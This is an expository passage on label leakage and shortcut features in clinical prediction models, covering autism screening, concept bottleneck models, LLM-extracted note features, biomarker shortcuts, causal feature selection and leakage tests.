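Bone and colleagues (2015), in *Applying machine learning to facilitate autism diagnostics*, objected that using eight ADOS scores does not shorten the examination. An examiner may base a score on behaviour from any part of the session, and researchers have established the scores' reliability only for complete sessions. *Neurodevelopmental heterogeneity and computational approaches for understanding autism* adds that examiners combine information from the whole encounter. An expert's score for one item may therefore include an overall opinion of the child, and a parent or a less experienced rater who watched for five minutes could not supply the same score.

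They also objected that Wall and colleagues had left out the children who are hardest to classify, those with milder signs on the autism spectrum. To test how much this mattered, Bone and colleagues retrained the same type of classifier on a newer version of the original database and on a second dataset with more controls. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% by chance.

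| ADOS scores available | Original database, autism or neither | Second dataset, autism or neither | Second dataset, milder cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 proposed | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| The other 21 | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| All 29 | 96% | 99% | 90% |

The original database had only 12 children without autism or milder signs, so its results are less decisive than they look. The classifier correctly classified 9 of them with the eight scores and 11 with all 29, so two children account for nearly the whole difference between the two sets of scores. The second dataset provides better evidence because it had 102 such children. Including the milder cases there lowered the result by 9 to 11 percentage points, both with the eight scores and with all 29. The official ADOS algorithm would have scored 100% in every comparison, because it defines the label.

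The 21 discarded scores predicted the diagnosis at least as well as the eight that Wall and colleagues had chosen. Bone and colleagues conclude that the discarded scores contain important information. But the examiner's overall impression may affect every score, in which case almost any group of scores would reflect it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of a child's scores come from the same session.

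Bone and colleagues partly confirmed the original result for the ADI-R. The seven items again reached 99% when the comparison left out people with intermediate results, but 89% when it included them, and 80% in the second dataset. They also accepted that this instrument is a better candidate for shortening, because an interviewer can ask and score some of its questions separately. Wall and colleagues had not tested the shorter interview by giving it to anyone.

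Bone and colleagues criticised using the instruments' own results as labels, but their experiments used the same kind of label. Later studies dealt with some of the objections. Duda, Kosmicki and Wall (2014), in *Testing the accuracy of an observation-based classifier for rapid detection of autism risk*, compared the shortened ADOS with clinicians' best-estimate diagnoses as well as with the ADOS algorithms, using 2,616 children, 283 of them not on the spectrum. *Identifying predictive features of autism spectrum disorders in a clinical sample* made the comparison harder by using as controls 288 adolescents and adults whom clinicians had suspected of having autism. Five items still performed close to the full ADOS, although the scores for those items came from full sessions. *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video* moved closer to the intended use by applying eight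 published classifiers to short home videos.

### Models that score concepts first

A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network as the rater. Experts choose a list of concepts, such as "enlarged heart", and people label a set of training cases with them. One part of the model, g, scores the concepts from the raw input x, and another part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

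Here ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the predicted label. This design is appealing because a doctor can read the concepts behind a prediction and correct a wrong one. Researchers call this correction an intervention. A hard concept is a yes or a no. A soft concept is a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to give the probability that the concept is present.

A soft score can contain information about more than the concept it is named after. Imagine 100 patients who all have an enlarged heart, 50 of whom have heart failure. The true concept is the same for every patient, so a model restricted to it would be right about half the time. But some of the X-rays also show fluid in the lungs, which is not on the list of concepts. Suppose g scores "enlarged heart" at 0.91 when fluid is present and 0.73 when it is not. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept prediction is 100% accurate.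 If fluid perfectly indicates heart failure, f can predict every label correctly from the "enlarged heart" score.

A score of 0.73 means "enlarged heart, no heart failure", but a doctor will read it as moderate confidence that the heart is enlarged. If the doctor corrects the score to 1 because the heart is plainly enlarged, the model's prediction may change to heart failure.

### Why joint training encourages leakage

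Koh and colleagues introduced three ways to train these models in 2020. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

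In the heart example, joint training favors concept scores of 0.73 and 0.91 over a score of 1 for every patient. Under the usual logarithmic loss, a concept that is present and scored p has a loss of −ln p. If g gives all 100 patients a score of 1, the concept loss is zero, but f receives the same input for every patient and the label loss is ln 2, or 0.69. With scores of 0.73 and 0.91, the average concept loss is 0.20 and the label loss can fall almost to zero. At λ = 1, this reduces the total loss from 0.69 to about 0.20.

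Raising λ above about 3.4 removes the incentive to use those two scores. But g could instead use 0.99 and 0.999, which have an average loss of only 0.0055, and the incentive would then last until λ reached about 125. This assumes that f can learn to distinguish such similar scores.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in a simple artificial task where the label was positive if either of two concepts was present. At λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the label more closely than they followed the concept. Parisini and colleagues also describe a possible medical case. A model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy may have concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model can infer the spread from the input, it may encode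 that information in the score for grade.

### Leakage without joint training

Researchers first suspected that joint training caused the leak and that training g without the label would prevent it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits. The label was whether a digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false and could not help predict the label. They then trained the model sequentially, and it predicted the label with 69% accuracy when it should have reached only 50%.

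This happens because a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, so the two get different scores even though neither is a four. The scores therefore preserve part of the layout of the original data, although g's training did not reward this, and f can use that layout to predict the label.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues measured the leak under joint training. Three independent concepts were each present half the time, and the label was positive if at least two were present. The model was given only two of the concepts. Their true values allow an AUROC of at most 0.875, because when the two differ, the label depends on the missing third. The model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, even though the concepts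 were independent in the data.

Mahinpei and colleagues also replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. They drew arbitrary dividing lines through the digit data, recorded which side of each line a digit fell on as a yes or no, and used those answers to predict whether the digit was odd or even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
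| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The soft scores did better every time, but 100 meaningless yes-or-no answers were also fairly informative. Good predictions from a long list of named concepts are therefore weak evidence that the names describe what matters.

According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), Havasi and colleagues warned in 2022 that correcting a leaky concept can have unpredictable effects, because the correction may also change the hidden information. They worked with models that predict concepts in sequence and with side channels, which are extra connections that carry information from the input to f while bypassing the named concepts.

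### Measuring the leak

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that the soft scores add to the hard ones:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty, as in the formula for defining features, and c is the hard version of the concepts. For the 100 heart patients, the hard concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label and the soft score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

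Parisini and colleagues compare each learned concept with the human annotation instead. They distinguish concepts-task leakage, in which a concept score contains more information about the label than the true concept does, from interconcept leakage, in which it contains too much information about another concept. They report that their two measures strongly predict how models respond when someone corrects the concepts, and do so better than earlier measures. They identify four main causes of leakage: overly flexible concept scores, missing concepts, too little weight on the concepts in training, and an f unsuited to the task.

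*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more intuitive measure. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, then trains a simple classifier on the least relevant ones and adds the others one at a time. If the model's scores for irrelevant concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the scores are leaking. The digit experiment with no fours or fives is an extreme case of this test.

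All three measures need concept labels, whether true or rounded, to compare with the scores. Those that use human annotations also treat the annotations as correct, so if the annotators knew the diagnosis, a network could reproduce their biased ratings exactly and show no leakage.

### What each remedy costs

Sequential training removes the direct incentive to encode the label in the concepts, but f can still use any information in the soft scores, as the digit experiment showed. Using hard concepts with independent training is stricter. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by definition, because f is trained only on the true concepts and, when the model is used, receives a yes or no for each one.

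Models that rely only on named concepts can be much less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga compared models that classified photographs of birds using 22 concepts. An independently trained model was right 47.6% of the time. A model with the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time, and it identified the concepts almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939 for the independently trained model.

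Adding a side channel does not guarantee that each named score carries information only about its own concept, or that f uses the named concepts. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their two-concept model an extra unnamed value, that value did not reliably encode the missing third concept, and the two named scores still contained information about it. Espinosa Zarlenga found that some models with large side channels hardly responded when someone corrected their concepts. He added a training penalty for predicting the wrong label when all the concepts are set to their true values. With this penalty, the bird model did respond to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the 5 inputs it weighted most heavily for a species matched those of the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

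Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign, since experts also give partial explanations and no one would choose a model that is wrong more than half the time. This argument is reasonable for bird photographs but less persuasive for a medical model whose label may be faulty, because the extra 26 percentage points measure agreement with labels from the same dataset. The 500 unnamed values could describe the shape of a beak, but in a hospital image they could also describe a watermark. He accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate and does not try to refute them, on the grounds that they apply to neural networks in general.

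### Features that language models extract from notes

Increasingly, developers can also produce named features by asking a large language model to read clinical notes and fill in a column such as "drug use". The column looks like an ordinary curated feature, but the model may have inferred its values from something else in the note.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, tested this on the social-history sections of hospital notes, which human annotators had already labelled. The models had to decide whether each note recorded current drug use, past drug use or neither. The researchers measured the false positive rate, the share of notes with no recorded drug use in which the model reported some. They compared this rate between notes that recorded current or past drinking and notes that did not.

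| Llama model and method | Notes with alcohol use | Notes without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37 |
| 70B, three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 37 |
| 70B, up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 35 |
| 70B, warning against assumptions | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35 |
| 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27 |
| 8B, before further training | 73.1% | 37.4% | 36 |
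| 8B, after training on similar notes | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20 |

Smoking had a similar effect. With instructions alone, the larger Llama model's false positive rate was 61.1% for notes that recorded smoking and 29.8% for the others. Step-by-step reasoning lowered these rates to 25.9% and 10.7%.

Sakib and colleagues describe the mitigations as substantial but incomplete, which is fair for the number of errors. The gap matters more to a developer who wants to use the "drug use" column as a feature, because it shows how much the column also reflects drinking. Examples and warnings hardly changed the gap. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it by about a quarter, and further training of the smaller model reduced it by more than 40%.

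Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients who have never used drugs, half of whom drink. At the first row's error rates, the column would wrongly mark 331 drinkers and 144 non-drinkers as drug users. It would distinguish drinkers from non-drinkers with an AUROC of 0.69. If a later model used the column to predict liver disease, "drug use" could appear to be a risk factor because the patients marked as drug users are more likely to drink.

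The errors also differed by sex. Among notes that recorded drinking, the larger Llama model wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. Qwen-72B, given three examples, instead made more of these errors for women (68.3%) than for men (60.6%), and smoking barely changed its error rate. A Llama model specialised for medicine had the widest alcohol gap, at 51 points, so medical training alone did not solve the problem. All the notes came from one database, and the researchers tested only openly available models.

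In the experiment, one substance stood in for another, but a diagnosis could affect an extracted feature in the same way. If a discharge summary says that the patient had a heart attack, a language model rating the patient's chest pain from that summary may rate it as more severe. This would be test review bias with a machine as the rater. Using only notes stored before the prediction time would exclude the final diagnosis, but not a doctor's early suspicion.

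A developer could also delete the words that reveal the answer before giving the notes to the language model. When Sakib and colleagues did this for alcohol, the larger Llama model's false positive rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. That is still almost twice the rate for notes without alcohol use, so most of the difference must come from something else in the notes, which the researchers did not identify.

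## Clinical markers whose link to the label changes between populations

A feature can cause a model to make errors at another hospital if its link to the label depends on which patients the training hospital sees or how that hospital treats them. This can happen even when the feature is measured accurately, scored by someone who doesn't know the diagnosis, and available well before the prediction time. In Bellamy and colleagues' terms, the path between the feature and the label is not conserved.

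### Why training favours the less reliable feature

Suppose half of the patients at a training hospital have a disease, and doctors record two yes-or-no features for each patient. Sign C is an effect of the disease and agrees with the label in 80% of patients at every hospital. Marker M records whether a blood value is raised, as it tends to be in patients with a second condition. Around the training hospital, that condition nearly always accompanies the disease, so M agrees with the label in 95% of patients. At a new hospital, the two conditions are unrelated, and M agrees with the label in 50% of patients. These rates are the same for patients with and without the disease, and C and M are independent among patients with the same label.

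Because of that independence, the best rule at the training hospital adds up the evidence from the two features. Each contributes its log-odds, with a plus sign if it is present and a minus sign if it is absent:

M: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

C: ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39

The rule predicts disease when the total is above zero. C can never outweigh M, so the prediction always follows M. The rule is therefore right for 95% of patients at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, where C alone would have been right for 80%.

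The rule's risk estimates also become badly wrong:

| M | C | Estimated risk (correct at the training hospital) | True risk at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 98.7% | 80% |
| Present | Absent | 82.6% | 20% |
| Absent | Present | 17.4% | 80% |
| Absent | Absent | 1.3% | 20% |

The AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.65. It stays above 0.5 because C still affects the ranking of patients with the same value of M, but C alone would give an AUROC of 0.80.

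Neither more patients from the training hospital nor a better algorithm would help, because this rule is already the best possible one at that hospital. A held-out test set from there would confirm the 95%.

Removing M in advance can also lower accuracy. The rule's accuracy at any new hospital equals the share of patients there for whom M agrees with the label, so C alone does better only where that share is below 80%. If M agreed with the label in 85% of patients, a developer who had dropped it as a precaution would have lost 5 percentage points of accuracy.

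### Cancer models that infer one marker from another

Tumour grade is a real example of such a marker, and it is a confounder for models that read microscope images of tumours. Developers hope that these models can predict molecular biomarkers, which normally require a laboratory test. The models' inputs are images rather than curated features, but the confounders are named clinical variables.

Dawood and colleagues examined leading models of this kind in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). They used more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. One biomarker was a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI),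 a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can predict the BRAF mutation fairly well by recognising tumours with MSI, even if it doesn't detect anything specific to BRAF.

Dawood and colleagues tested for this by stratification, which means evaluating a model separately within groups of patients with the same value of the suspected confounder. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that 100 of these 200 have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI would have a sensitivity of 100/140 and a specificity of 760/860 for BRAF mutation, giving an AUROC of 0.80. Within each group, the model would give every tumour the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

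In the real data, accuracy fell substantially within groups such as high-grade breast cancers or MSI-positive tumours. The models also added little to what pathologists already knew. On certain tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, while predictions based only on tumour grade, which pathologists assign from the same kind of image, were right about 75% of the time.

Stratifying by grade isn't conclusive by itself. Tumours of the same grade look more alike, so even a model that had learned the right signal might do somewhat worse within one grade. The comparison with grade makes a shortcut more likely, because it shows how much of the score a model could get without any signal specific to the biomarker.

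A model that infers BRAF from MSI can be harmful even where the two occur together as often as before. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes Dawood and colleagues as warning that confusing the two "would misguide treatment selection", because they call for different treatments. Patients who have only one of the two are most at risk of the wrong treatment, and a model can have a high overall AUROC even if it often misclassifies them.

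### A marker whose link researchers could break

Dawood and colleagues could separate patients by MSI status, but they could not change a tumour's MSI status alone. Researchers in numerical optimisation can make that kind of change. Tanaka and colleagues stretched each test problem's values without changing their order, which altered the expert-designed features but not the right answers.

Their definition of a shortcut fits the two-feature example closely. With c for the core part of the input, s for the spurious part and I for added information, as in the formula for defining features, it requires

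I(y; s | c) > 0 in training, and I(y; s | c) = 0 in deployment

Marker M meets both conditions. It adds a great deal to C at the training hospital and nothing at the new one.

The features came from 24 standard test functions, with 2,400 versions for training and 240 for testing. The model used 59 features to predict how often one search algorithm would beat another. Stretching could not affect 36 of them, because they depended only on the order of the values or on where the sampled points lay, but it changed the other 23. Tanaka and colleagues also tried computing all the features from the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves.

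| Features given to the model | R², original problems | R², stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, from values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| The 36 unaffected by stretching | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| From values and ranks together | About 0.85 | 0.25 or less |

The last row shows that adding better features may not fix a shortcut. The model had every rank-based feature available and could have scored 0.66 on the stretched problems, but it relied on the values because they worked better in training. Similarly, the rule in the hospital example used M even though C was available.

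The rank-based features scored lower than the full set on the original problems, so a developer with only an ordinary test set would have rejected them. The result of 0.23 may also be higher than is typical. With four other random ways of stretching the problems, the first model's R² was between −0.04 and 0.13. A negative R² means that the model did worse than predicting the average every time.

Adding a stretched copy of each training problem helped, because it broke the link between the values and the answer during training. The model with both sets of features then reached 0.69 on new kinds of stretching. Adding the same number of ordinary problems did not produce this gain.

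When Tanaka and colleagues studied two algorithms that do use the values to search, removing the values no longer solved the problem. Stretching changed how well those algorithms performed, and every set of features had a negative R² on the stretched problems. A developer must therefore know what determines the right answer before deciding which features are spurious. Tanaka and colleagues knew this from the algorithms' design and could check it by rerunning them, but nobody can rerun a patient's illness with a different value of M.

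### Keeping only the causes of a disease

Without such experiments, a developer might use medical knowledge about causes to choose features. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, argue that models built on the causes of a disease are likely to remain accurate in more places than models built on its effects. They assume that how common a cause is and how strongly it produces its effect can change independently.

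The gene variant APOE ε4 is a known cause of Alzheimer's disease. Suppose that 30% of carriers and 10% of other people in an older population have the disease. In a second population where carriers are twice as common, more people will have the disease, but the rates of 30% and 10% can stay the same. A model that uses only this variant would then still give correct risks.

The second predictor is a high level of tau protein in the spinal fluid, an effect of the disease. Suppose that 90% of people with Alzheimer's and 20% of people without it have high tau, both in a memory clinic and in the general population. In the clinic, where half of the patients have the disease, a person with high tau has an 82% chance of having it. In the general population, where 10% have it, the chance is 33%. A model trained on the clinic's patients would greatly overestimate the risk in the general population,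 even though the disease affects tau in the same way in both.

This is a weaker reason to exclude effects than it may seem, because high tau still multiplies the odds of disease by 4.5 in both populations. A developer who knows how common the disease is in the new population can therefore correct the estimates without dropping tau. Tau would also be much better than the gene variant at distinguishing patients who have the disease from those who don't. In the two-feature example, the feature worth keeping, C, is an effect of the disease, so a policy of using only causes would discard it along with M.

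Piccininni and colleagues recommend using the outcome's Markov blanket as predictors, rather than only its causes. The Markov blanket is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting the outcome. In a causal diagram, it normally consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. They tested this on 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 25 variables and 10,000 observations, and measured how far the predicted risks were from the observed ones.

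| Method | Average number of features | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Markov blanket | 4.0 | 0.0188 |
| Logistic regression, all variables | 24 | 0.0196 |
| Logistic regression, direct causes only | 1.2 | 0.0222 |
| Random forest, all variables | 24 | 0.0413 |

Models that used only the direct causes had larger errors than logistic models that used all the variables. Models that used the Markov blanket did best, though they were only very slightly better than models that used all the variables. Their main benefit was that they needed only a sixth as many features.

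The simulation can't show whether any of these models would work in a new population, because Piccininni and colleagues tested each one on data from the same simulated population it was trained on. The simulation also favored the Markov blanket by assuming perfect knowledge of the causal diagram, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that tries to find the stable features without a causal diagram. Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, needs training data from several environments, such as hospitals. One part of the model, φ, turns the patient's features into a summary, and another part, f, makes a prediction from that summary. Training looks for the φ and f that minimise

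Σₑ Rᵉ(f ∘ φ), subject to f being the best possible predictor from φ in every environment e

where Rᵉ is the model's average error in environment e.

Suppose a developer has data from two hospitals. M agrees with the label in 95% of patients at the first and 85% at the second, while C agrees in 80% at both. For accurate probabilities, the best weight for M is 2.94 at the first hospital and 1.73 at the second, so a model that uses M breaks the constraint that the same weight be best at both. The best weight for C is 1.39 at both hospitals, so a model that uses only C satisfies the constraint. Ordinary training on the combined data would give M a weight of about 2.20, and the model's predictions would still always match M.

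The method depends heavily on which hospitals are chosen. If M agreed with the label in 95% of patients at both hospitals, it would satisfy the constraint, so IRM would have no basis for rejecting it, even if M were unreliable at a third hospital. The constraint can also reject a good feature. If half of the patients at one hospital had the disease but only 10% at the other, a patient with sign C would have an 80% risk at the first and a 31% risk at the second. No single predictor based on C would then be best at both hospitals, although C is equally reliable at each.

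*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) shows that a hidden common cause creates a more serious problem. For example, a feature x might run from 1 to 3 at one hospital, with the outcome y rising from 11 to 13. At a second hospital, x might run from 11 to 13, with y rising from 1 to 3. The outcome increases with x at both hospitals, but a single line fitted to all the points slopes downwards because some unrecorded difference between the hospitals affects both x and y.

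Reddy and colleagues simulated data with this pattern. Ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM and two other methods designed for changing environments. Giving the model information about each environment, such as the average and spread of x there, recovered the right direction. In this situation, a model needs information about how the hospitals differ, which is the kind of information that IRM tries to remove.

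### Sixteen comparisons of causal and complete feature sets

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the most extensive test of causal selection. It covers 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, all using tabular data with features that people can interpret. The data for each task fell into natural groups, or domains, so Nastl and Hardt could train a model on some and test it on another. For example, they trained a model to predict income in other regions of the United States and tested it on New England. They also trained a model to predict unemployment among people at other education levels and tested it on people without a high school diploma.

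For each task, they used published research and expert advice to sort the features:

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects them. For diabetes, these were sex, education, marital status and former smoking.
- *Arguably causal* features include all of the causal ones, plus any that plausibly affect the target even if the target may also affect them. Obesity and diet are examples, since people often change what they eat after a diabetes diagnosis.
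- *Anti-causal* features are effects of the target, such as high blood pressure and heart disease in people with diabetes.

The sets differed greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, using methods that ranged from boosted decision trees to recent neural networks. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models with only the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the strictly causal features did worst.

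Supporters of causal selection might accept lower accuracy in exchange for stability, so Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domains. In the two-feature example, the gap is −45 percentage points with M and zero with C alone. In the real data, models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop than the causal models in 7 tasks. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for every patient. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome.

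Five tasks had anti-causal features, which the argument about tau gives reason to distrust. Models using only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Still, adding these features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four other methods based on causal ideas on eight tasks. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features, and most scored between those models and the ones trained on strictly causal features. They note that Rosenfeld and colleagues had already identified major failure cases of IRM in 2021. Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms that search the data for causes, but these seldom found any.

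Misclassified features probably do not explain the results. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing each causal feature in turn and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. No subset was significantly better than the full set, except for a few in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

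### What the result means for choosing features

Causal selection comes with a theoretical guarantee about the worst case. If the features include all the direct causes of the label, and the way these causes produce it stays the same, a model based on those causes has the lowest possible error under the most damaging change to the features. In the example, if M disagreed with the label for every patient at some hospital, a rule that followed M would always be wrong there, while one that followed C would still be right 80% of the time.

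Most new hospitals are much less extreme than that. C alone does better only if M's agreement falls by more than 15 percentage points, and Nastl and Hardt's simulations showed that causal features do best only after a strong shift. The real domains they studied seem to have shifted less. They offer a simple explanation for why using all the features works in those domains. If two domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both, the best predictor for one domain is also the best for the other.

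Reddy and colleagues offer another explanation. Datasets often omit some causes of an outcome, and a feature that isn't a cause may stand in for one of them. For instance, a model that predicts death from hospital records may have no measure of frailty, but a note that a patient uses a walking frame carries some of the same information. Excluding the note because walking frames don't cause death would make the model worse at every hospital where frail patients use them. Including such a feature helps only while its link to the missing cause holds.

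Nastl and Hardt's comparison doesn't separate the effect of causality from the effect of having less information. A model that predicts death from 5 features will usually do worse than one that uses 7,491, whichever 5 are chosen. For sepsis, the full set had only one more feature than the arguably causal set, so comparing those two reveals little. But a developer who kept only clear causes would also lose information, and in these tasks that loss outweighed any gain in stability. The results are therefore still good evidence against causal selection as a general rule.

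Evidence from other studies is mixed. *CAFE* (2026) constructs new features using an approximate causal diagram as a guide, without excluding any features outright. It reports that, on US census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved to other states or a later year. A rival method that built features from correlations did worse than the unmodified features in two of the three tests. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model restricted to causal variables also predicted well when trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones, but a version that added the non-causal variables did even better. These results suggest that causal knowledge may help as a guide, but they don't support using it to delete features.

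Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory. They suggest that causal methods may still be useful for predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system, and for the pneumonia problem in which asthma appeared to be protective. Sending patients with asthma home would be a much larger change than moving a model from one American region to another, because it would remove the treatment that made asthma appear protective.

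### Why the result may not apply to features produced by labelling

Nastl and Hardt scored every model by its agreement with the recorded label, and the same kind of procedure produced the labels in every domain of a task. Their results are therefore weak evidence about features that predict the label because of how it was made. In a comparison like theirs, a model that predicted the liver score from bilirubin would beat a model without bilirubin in every domain and appear to generalise perfectly.

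Nastl and Hardt's unemployment task may contain a mild example. One of its anti-causal features is whether the person worked last week. By the usual official definition, someone who did is not unemployed, so the feature is nearly an input to the label. The definition is the same for people with and without a high school diploma, so moving a model between education levels would not expose the problem. One of the algorithms that search for causes selected the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though Nastl and Hardt regard it as an effect.

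Sorting features by cause and effect does not solve this, because whether a feature is a cause or an effect depends on how the target is defined. If the target is the recorded liver score, bilirubin is a direct cause, and a developer who keeps only causes will keep it. If the target is the liver disease, bilirubin is an effect, and the same developer will remove it along with every other useful sign of the disease. The Markov blanket would include it in both cases. In their Alzheimer's example, Piccininni and colleagues define the disease by its underlying pathology but acknowledge that doctors usually include its direct effects in the diagnostic criteria.

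Diagnostic codes finalised after discharge would improve predictions of death in the archived records of almost any American hospital, so a comparison across hospitals would also favour keeping them. A developer can exclude them based on when they were stored, without deciding whether they are causes or effects.

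## Tests that find label proxies within the development data

A developer often has to look for label proxies in a single dataset, before anyone has collected patient data from another hospital or obtained an independent label. The held-out test set doesn't reveal them, because a proxy predicts the labels there just as well as in the training data.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, demonstrates this with 40 simulated patients who have three records each. A logistic regression on three features of pure noise had an AUROC of 0.54 in cross-validation, which repeats the split until every record has been in the test part once. Adding a feature computed from the labels, the share of each patient's records that were positive, raised the AUROC to 0.92. Both runs used the same splits, which kept each patient's records together.

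A weaker version of this limit applies to every calculation on the data. Two hospitals could have identical tables, each with a column called "marker", even though a laboratory measured the marker before the diagnosis at one hospital and a clerk filled in the column from the diagnosis at the other. Every statistic would have the same value for both tables, so none could be used to determine which column came from the diagnosis. The tests below can identify suspicious columns, but someone still has to find out where the values came from.

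### Scoring each feature alone

The quickest test uses each feature alone to predict the label and computes its AUROC. The developer then ranks the features by AUROC and investigates those at the top. Korkmaz's package flags any feature that scores at least 0.90. The test works well for finding a copy of the label, or a single measurement that determines it, as bilirubin determines the liver score.

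It works badly when the label combines many features. Suppose a screening label is positive when a child has more than three of ten signs, and each sign is present in half of all children, independently of the others. Of every 1,024 children, 848 will have a positive label. Any one sign is present in 466 of those 848 and absent in 130 of the other 176, so its AUROC is

(466/848 + 130/176) / 2 = (0.55 + 0.74) / 2 = 0.64

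None of the ten signs would come near the threshold, although together they determine the label completely.

An AUROC threshold also misses rare proxies. A code for brain death was among the strongest predictors of death in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. If 5% of the patients who die have such a code and no survivor does, its AUROC is only 0.525, even though every patient with the code dies. A developer can catch these proxies by also listing the share of positive labels among patients with each code. A high AUROC doesn't prove that a feature is a proxy either, because some legitimate medical tests exceed 0.90.

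### Comparing the label with a suspected rule

A developer who suspects that a formula produced the label can test this directly with a cross-tabulation, which counts the patients with each combination of recorded label and formula result.

*Label leakage unmasked*, published in June 2026, applied this test to two public autism-screening datasets as part of a five-stage audit procedure called CLEAR-RD. One dataset covers 1,054 toddlers and uses a ten-item questionnaire, the Q-CHAT-10. The other covers 6,075 children, adolescents and adults and uses another ten-item questionnaire, the AQ-10. Both contain a total score and a yes-or-no label for autistic traits.

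| Suspected rule | Rule yes, label yes | Rule yes, label no | Rule no, label yes | Rule no, label no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers: score above 3 | 728 | 0 | 0 | 326 |
| AQ-10: score of 6 or more | 1,804 | 1,076 | 0 | 3,195 |

The toddler rule has no exceptions. The audit describes the AQ-10 rule as approximate because 1,076 people scored at least 6 without receiving a positive label. But when the audit's models had the score among their features, they predicted the labels of the two combined datasets with an F1 of 1.000. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.) That result would be very unlikely if the AQ-10 label followed the score only loosely.

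More likely, the audit tested the wrong cut-off. If the real rule were a score of 7 or more, and 1,076 people scored exactly 6, the table would look the same. The audit doesn't report how many people had each score, so this is a guess. Cross-tabulating the label against one cut-off can confirm only a rule that someone has thought of, so it is safer to tabulate the label against every value of the score.

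The two-step additive-model test, described earlier for the Mannheim data, needs no guess about the cut-off because it learns the shape of the rule.

### Removing groups of features

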